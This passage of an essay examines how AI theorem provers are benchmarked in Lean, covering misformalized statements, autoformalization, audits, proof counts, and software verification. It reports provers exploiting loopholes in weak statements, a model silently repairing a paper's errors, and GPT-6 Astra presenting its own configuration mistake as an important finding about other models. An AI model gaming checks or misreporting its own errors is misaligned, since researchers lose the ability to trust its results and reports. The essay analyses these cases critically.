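All five provers lost between 5 and 10 points, and their order stayed the same. The faulty benchmark therefore ranked the provers reasonably well, although it overstated how many competition problems each could solve. In general, a faulty benchmark isn't a reliable way to rank provers. Two provers a point apart could easily change places, and a prover trained to look for loopholes would gain more from weak statements than one without that training.

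The discrepancy is larger when a system also has to write the formal statement. Ospanov and colleagues gave the English problems to a translation model and passed its Lean statements to a prover. With the best pairing of the two, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 percent of the test problems, but the figure fell to 49.2 percent once the researchers excluded proofs of heavily simplified versions of the original competition problems. With the corrected benchmark, the two figures were 74.2 and 69.7 percent, so most of the gap seems to have come from the benchmark's wording.

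### Two kinds of translation

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, people have already stated a theorem faithfully in Lean, and an AI system uses a written proof to guide its search for a Lean proof. The system succeeds as soon as Lean accepts a proof. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text and preserve the meaning of every definition, claim and argument.

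Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument up in Lean. The model worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Someone who took Lean's acceptance of that proof as a check of the written one would be misled.

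They then apply the distinction to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if an external force acts on the fluid, which settles two of the four alternatives in the official problem. The company published a long paper and a Lean proof.

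Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean version and found that they differ in places. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. The paper sums a series whose terms shrink like a third power, and the Lean version uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. A later estimate on the fluid's pressure has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument.

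None of this affects the formal proof. The weaker lemma was evidently strong enough, since the kernel accepted the final theorem that depends on it. The formal statement of that theorem comes from the Formal Conjectures repository, and OpenAI changed only technical details such as notation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is proved and don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other.

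I would be easy to dismiss this as a quarrel about presentation, but mathematicians read proofs largely to learn methods they can use elsewhere. 

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority and no substitute for working through the argument oneself.

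Formalization can also expose errors in a written proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) is an algebra paper whose author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize it. On the second day, the formalization revealed gaps in two of the arguments, which several independent AI reviews had missed. The model repaired both the Lean code and the paper's arguments. In the polynomial example, the repairs did not go back into the paper, and readers don't learn about a mistake when a system fixes it silently.

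The second task, translating whole texts, has gone worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into some 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book for which Meta reported 56 percent of the target statements done, and could not find any statement without a fatal error.

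### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate faithfully. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials in the variables n and x₁ to x₉ with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one polynomial and defines N as the least natural number n for which no natural numbers x₁ to x₉ make the polynomial equal zero. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

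The remark is school algebra if N exists. If every n has a solution, there is no N, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate. To decide, the translator must find out whether N exists:

1. For a single value of n, deciding whether the equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can solve it in general.
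2. Suppose the translator had an oracle that answered every question of that kind. It could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would find N if there was one.
3. If there is no N, this search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for every polynomial either, even with the oracle.

Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists" need stronger oracles, and there is no highest level. In this sense, resolving such ambiguities is harder than any fixed level of computation.

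Compiling the translation doesn't show whether it says what was intended. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the author's definition gives N no value.

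The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary texts. It covers a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or declare that none exists. The paper's appendix makes clear that it does not cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell". The theorem also concerns the worst case. No program can decide in general whether a first-order statement is provable, yet provers have proved tens of thousands of Mizar theorems. In ordinary texts, an author who writes "the least n such that" has normally shown that such an n exists.

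A translator could also make the doubt explicit and write "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Most mathematicians would probably welcome this change, though one could object that it alters what the author said, since the author took N for granted. If the limit applies to programs, it presumably applies to people too, so it's no reason to prefer human translators.

Most importantly, auditors find a different kind of ambiguity. Browning and colleagues mention papers that refer to "the Fourier transform" or "a solution" of an equation when each term has several accepted meanings. An expert usually knows which one the author meant. Audits are the way to find out how often a translator gets such terms wrong, and their evidence supports Bastounis and colleagues' warning much better than the theorem does.

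### Having experts read the statement

The most direct remedy is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the statement, but this is slow. Browning and colleagues, a team of experienced Lean users, took ten months to write 50 statements, and they started with the easiest. They reviewed every statement in depth, but AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them (22 percent), so expert review alone was not enough. Combining expert review with AI audits seems to have worked well, since nobody had reported another misformalization by early October, when AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 theorems.

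AI reviewers are less reliable on their own. In tests reported in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of known errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were right. That is acceptable if a person goes through the alarms. *Fyan* (2026) describes a more careful AI audit that compares a statement with its source piece by piece. The audit raised 39 false alarms on 835 statements, at about 20 times the cost of asking the model for a verdict.

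Using an AI judge to choose among many translations is riskier. Ospanov and colleagues let a translation model make up to 128 attempts at each problem. An AI judge accepted translations for 97.5 percent of the test problems, while human experts accepted them for 62.7 percent. With one attempt per problem, the AI judge had been slightly stricter than the experts. Extra attempts are harmless when a kernel checks the proofs, because a wrong proof fails every time. A fallible judge may accept a wrong translation, and each extra attempt adds another chance of that error.

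### Testing definitions and statements

We can test a definition the way programmers test software, by trying it on cases where we know the answer. The Formal Conjectures repository once defined a polynomial "with odd coefficients" as one whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake immediately. The repository's maintainers now ask contributors to prove such facts about new definitions, and these tests, together with supporting lemmas, make up 36 percent of its 7,559 statements.

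This method checks only the cases people think to test. Someone who forgot about 0 when writing the definition may well forget it again when writing the tests.

Running a prover on the statement can catch what the author overlooked. A quick disproof usually means a condition is missing, and a surprisingly easy proof suggests the statement is too weak. The audit of ProofNet combined three rounds of manual reading with a search for counterexamples and runs of an AI prover. The researchers then inspected the prover's proofs for exploited flaws. For problems with known solutions, a full proof is even better evidence that the statement says what was intended. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark with 200 Lean statements, includes proofs of 50 solved ones for this reason.

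Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a sign that the statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed more and more drastic rewrites of the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a proof stays stuck. This advice is of limited use on open problems, where even correct statements have no known proof.

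### Comparing independent translations

Two people or systems can also translate a claim separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. For example, one ProofNet exercise is about perfect sets, a notion from topology. The original version spells out the definition, a closed set that equals its set of cluster points, while a later version uses a definition added to Mathlib in the meantime. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are. After that proof, one definition can be wrong only if the other is wrong in an equivalent way.

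Two translators can make the same mistake. If both forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0, they would write equivalent false versions of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two copies of the same language model are hardly independent, so they may make the same mistake.

Proving two statements equivalent also shows little about whether they mean the same thing once both have been proved. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so "A holds if and only if B holds" is easy to prove once A and B have both been proved, even if A is Fermat's Last Theorem and B is 2 + 2 = 4. Comparing the definitions inside the statements is therefore more useful, as is comparing the statements before anyone has proved either. For the classification of finite simple groups, this would mean having a second team define the sporadic groups without looking at Tau Ceti, and then proving that each pair of definitions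 describes the same group.

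## What does a count of proofs fail to measure?

A count of proofs doesn't measure how hard the theorems were, how the system handles false conjectures, or whether anyone can learn from its proofs. Every proof counted is genuine if the kernel is sound and the formal statements are faithful. Outside mathematics, a checked proof guarantees less, because it depends on assumptions about the world or about what a program should do.

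### Every theorem counts once

A proof count gives a routine lemma the same weight as a hard theorem. Suppose a test has 90 routine lemmas and 10 hard theorems. System A proves 60 lemmas and no theorems, while system B proves 50 lemmas and all 10 theorems. Both score 60 percent, although only B proved any hard theorems. Someone who wants a tool to fill small gaps in a formal proof might still prefer A.

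Real provers with similar counts also differ in what they can prove. Urban and Vyskočil report a 2007 run on 12,529 Mizar theorems with human premises, in which E proved 5,661 and SPASS proved 5,775, a difference of less than one percentage point. Together the provers found proofs of 6,500 theorems, so SPASS proved 839 that E did not, and E proved 725 that SPASS did not. For nearly a quarter of the 6,500, only one of the two provers found a proof.

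One remedy is to weight each theorem by its difficulty. The TPTP problem collection rates problems from 0 to 1 by the share of leading provers that fail on them. If the lemmas in the invented test were rated 0.1 and the hard theorems 0.9, A would get 6 points and B would get 14. But these ratings measure difficulty for current provers, not mathematical depth. A tedious lemma with hundreds of cases can be rated near 1, and ratings fall as provers improve.

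Researchers could instead weight a theorem by the number of later proofs that use it, since a formal library records this. The highest weights would then go to elementary facts such as x·1 = x, which are widely useful and usually easy to prove. The simplest option may be to report separate counts for easy and hard theorems and let readers weight them.

Another remedy is to count only theorems that no earlier system had proved. In the 2007 run, two versions of Vampire and a hybrid built from it added 1,194 theorems to the 6,500. This count measures how much a new system adds to existing tools, but it makes credit depend on which system came first. The hybrid proved 6,411 theorems by itself, almost as many as E and SPASS combined, but at most 1,194 of them would count as new.

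### Every test theorem is true

A formal library contains only statements that a proof assistant has accepted, so a test on its theorems includes no false conjectures. Such a test doesn't measure skill at finding countermodels, and a system that never considers whether a conjecture might be false is not penalized. None of the five provers in the 2007 run found a countermodel, as one would hope if the translation was correct.

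Recognizing false statements is useful in practice because people who write formal proofs often forget a condition and state something false. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is false if the variables can be zero. A tool that points out the case a = b = c = 0 helps the user more than one that runs out of time, but neither result adds to a count of proofs.

Seeing which conditions a statement needs is also a large part of mathematical skill. Benjamin Friedman's essay for Proofs and Prompts describes a conversation in which a well-known mathematician quickly identified the assumptions a problem required. Friedman and an advisor had needed several months to reach the same conclusion.

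A test could include false conjectures without needing human judges. In first-order logic, the usual way to show that a conjecture does not follow from the axioms is to give a countermodel, a structure that satisfies the axioms but not the conjecture. For example, the group axioms imply neither the conjecture that x·y = y·x for all x and y nor its negation, because some groups satisfy the conjecture and others do not. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group in which x·y and y·x can differ. A program can confirm that this group is a countermodel by checking the axioms and the conjecture on all six elements. Some conjectures have only infinite countermodels, which are harder to write down and check.

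The CASC competition has had a division in which a prover scores by showing that a conjecture does not follow from the axioms. In Lean, a system can disprove a statement by proving its negation, and the kernel checks that proof like any other. Benchmarks of open problems, such as the 68 Erdős problems and the OEIS conjectures, accept an answer in either direction, so the system has to decide whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. These problems are far too hard to show how well most systems handle ordinary false statements.

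An easier test could take theorems from a library and delete one condition from half of them. The system would have to prove or disprove each statement, and a correct guess without a proof would not count. Someone would first have to determine which altered statements were false, since a theorem sometimes remains true without one of its conditions.

### Proofs that are hard to learn from

A proof adds one to the count whether it is clear or unreadable. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Anthropic's formal version, which has about 100,000 lines of Lean for each published page. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the published proof could cite a large literature, while the formal one had to include whatever Mathlib lacked. Even so, the formal version is too long for anyone to learn number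 theory by reading it.

The mathematician Henry Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he describes many of their solutions as cryptic and full of unnecessary calculations. They may be correct and contain new ideas, but they can be slow and unpleasant to work through. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that somebody has to clean up later. Mathematicians get less credit for cleaning up a proof than for finding it, so the cleanup may never get done.

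People can rely on a theorem with a checked proof even if they can't follow the proof. Cohn's remark that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all" therefore goes a little too far for checked proofs. But a good solution can also lead to more research. Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem that Cohn had worked on for years opened up several lines of research to which Cohn could then contribute. A proof count would record that solution as one theorem, the same as a proof that nobody could follow.

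A program can easily measure some features of a good proof, such as how few lines or premises it uses, though a short proof can be very obscure. It can also record how often later proofs reuse a lemma, which is probably a better sign of value, but the data take years to collect. In AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra's score did not depend on whether anyone else could use its extra lemmas.

### The Fields Medallists' declaration

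What proof counts leave out became a matter of public dispute in September 2026, when Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but think it is harmful for companies to use such problems as a benchmark. They consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

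They argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies now produce answers too quickly for this process to keep up, and announce them without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

In *Math 2.0*, a talk given a month later, Tao (2026) described solved problems as a largely accurate proxy while proofs were scarce, but a misaligned one now that proofs are abundant. The likely reason is that people could seldom solve a hard problem without first understanding the subject better, so the number of solutions rose with understanding. If a machine can produce solutions by another route, their number can rise without any gain in understanding.

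Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

Gowers gives a good example of learning that a count of proofs would not measure. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of n-th powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n). His attempt to prove the theorem failed, but because of it he later understood the theory of differences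 much better.

Other critics of the declaration defend the results themselves. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. On this view, they can build on a checked machine proof in the same way. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so counting output was a problem before AI.

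There is also a good case for keeping the proof count as a test. It measures something narrower than understanding, but anyone can repeat the measurement and get the same answer. According to Tao, mathematicians may disagree about which mathematics is interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof. A score for insight would depend on judges, who differ. Even First Proof's referees, who had the easier job of deciding whether proofs were correct, had to make a difficult distinction between minor and major revisions.

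The medallists mainly object to treating solved problems as the goal of mathematics. Their objection still allows solved problems to be used to compare systems, but the two uses are hard to keep separate. Tao explains that AI companies prioritize mathematical problem-solving over other applications partly because its results are so easy to verify. A convenient test can therefore influence which abilities companies develop, and clear explanation is harder to reward automatically.

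### When the axioms are about the world

The same method works on any collection of formal statements, including ones about everyday life. SUMO (the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology) and Cyc are large knowledge bases with axioms about things such as objects, places and events. CASC's large-theory contests have used problems from both, and Urban and Vyskočil report that MaLARea has worked successfully on SUMO.

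A proof from such a knowledge base shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may still be false of the world because the axioms may be wrong. Suppose a knowledge base contains three axioms: every bird can fly, every penguin is a bird, and Pip is a penguin. A prover can derive that Pip can fly, and this valid proof would count in a contest even though its conclusion is false.

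This problem is more likely to affect longer proofs. If each axiom had a 99 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that ten axioms were all true would be about 90 percent. For 32 axioms, the number of library facts in the automatic proof of the Fibonacci theorem, it would be about 72 percent. Mathematicians don't have this worry about the Mizar library, because everything in it is proved from a few axioms of set theory and the proofs are checked.

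Suppose someone notices the mistake about Pip and adds "no penguin can fly" without removing the axiom about birds. The knowledge base is then inconsistent, so a prover can derive any statement from it, including false ones. A perfect score on questions from this knowledge base would be worthless. A learner rewarded for finding proofs might learn to select the contradictory axioms, as MaLARea did with the faulty Isabelle translation.

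Provers that work by contradiction allow a partial check. If a prover reaches a contradiction without using the negated conjecture, the axioms must contradict each other, and a program can flag the proof. The proof about Paris would fail this check because it needs only the axioms about Pip. The check may miss some cases, because a proof can use the negated conjecture even when the axioms alone would have been enough.

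### When the theorem is about a program

Software is a more promising extension, because a program's code is itself precise. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

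Proving something about a program requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. The project built its specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude had to prove that no input below a certain size could cause a crash, so the proof covers inputs that the test never tried.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 entry points, about two per library, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. It also assumes that the computer behaves like the project's model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Summarizing the result as "123 verified libraries" would be misleading because the guarantee excludes code that these entry points never reach.

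OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Users mainly want the program not to crash, and they can benefit from the proofs without reading them, so the objection about understanding has much less force here than in mathematics.

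But a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A sorting program that returned every list unchanged would satisfy a no-crash specification. The project also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to its published standard. Someone then has to check that the formal specification matches the standard, which is the problem of misformalization again.

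Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalize some of the company's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, which gives them an interest in making this argument, but they are right, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof can leave a requirement out of both.

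### Does success carry over to tasks without a checker?

Most work has neither a kernel to check it nor a complete specification. A proof count would help predict performance on such work if systems that prove many theorems were also reliably better at it, but Tao thinks AI ability is very uneven, with far weaker results on tasks that are subjective or depend on the real world.

Strong results in mathematics may not carry over even to programming. Lee compares models on indexes compiled by the research group Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

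Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra, despite its record in mathematics, only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lead, at 65 percent. Hong and colleagues count 65 percent as a failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

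Astra made one of those mistakes in a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Lean would have returned an error message for a comparable mistake in a proof, and Astra could have corrected it. The experiment had no such check, so the mistake wasn't caught until a person read the result.

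In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. A model could therefore have the best benchmark scores and still not do this work well enough.

This evidence is too limited to settle much about proof counts. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks, all from one organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). With six models, the correlation between proof scores and work scores would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks make the models look somewhat worse than a full sample of the work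 would.

The tasks also differ from theorem proving in many ways besides lacking a checker. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This could be because AI does best where success is easy to check, or because clearly defined tasks are easier. A fairer experiment would train two copies of a model identically, except for giving one extra training on formal proofs, and then compare them on work that people have to judge.
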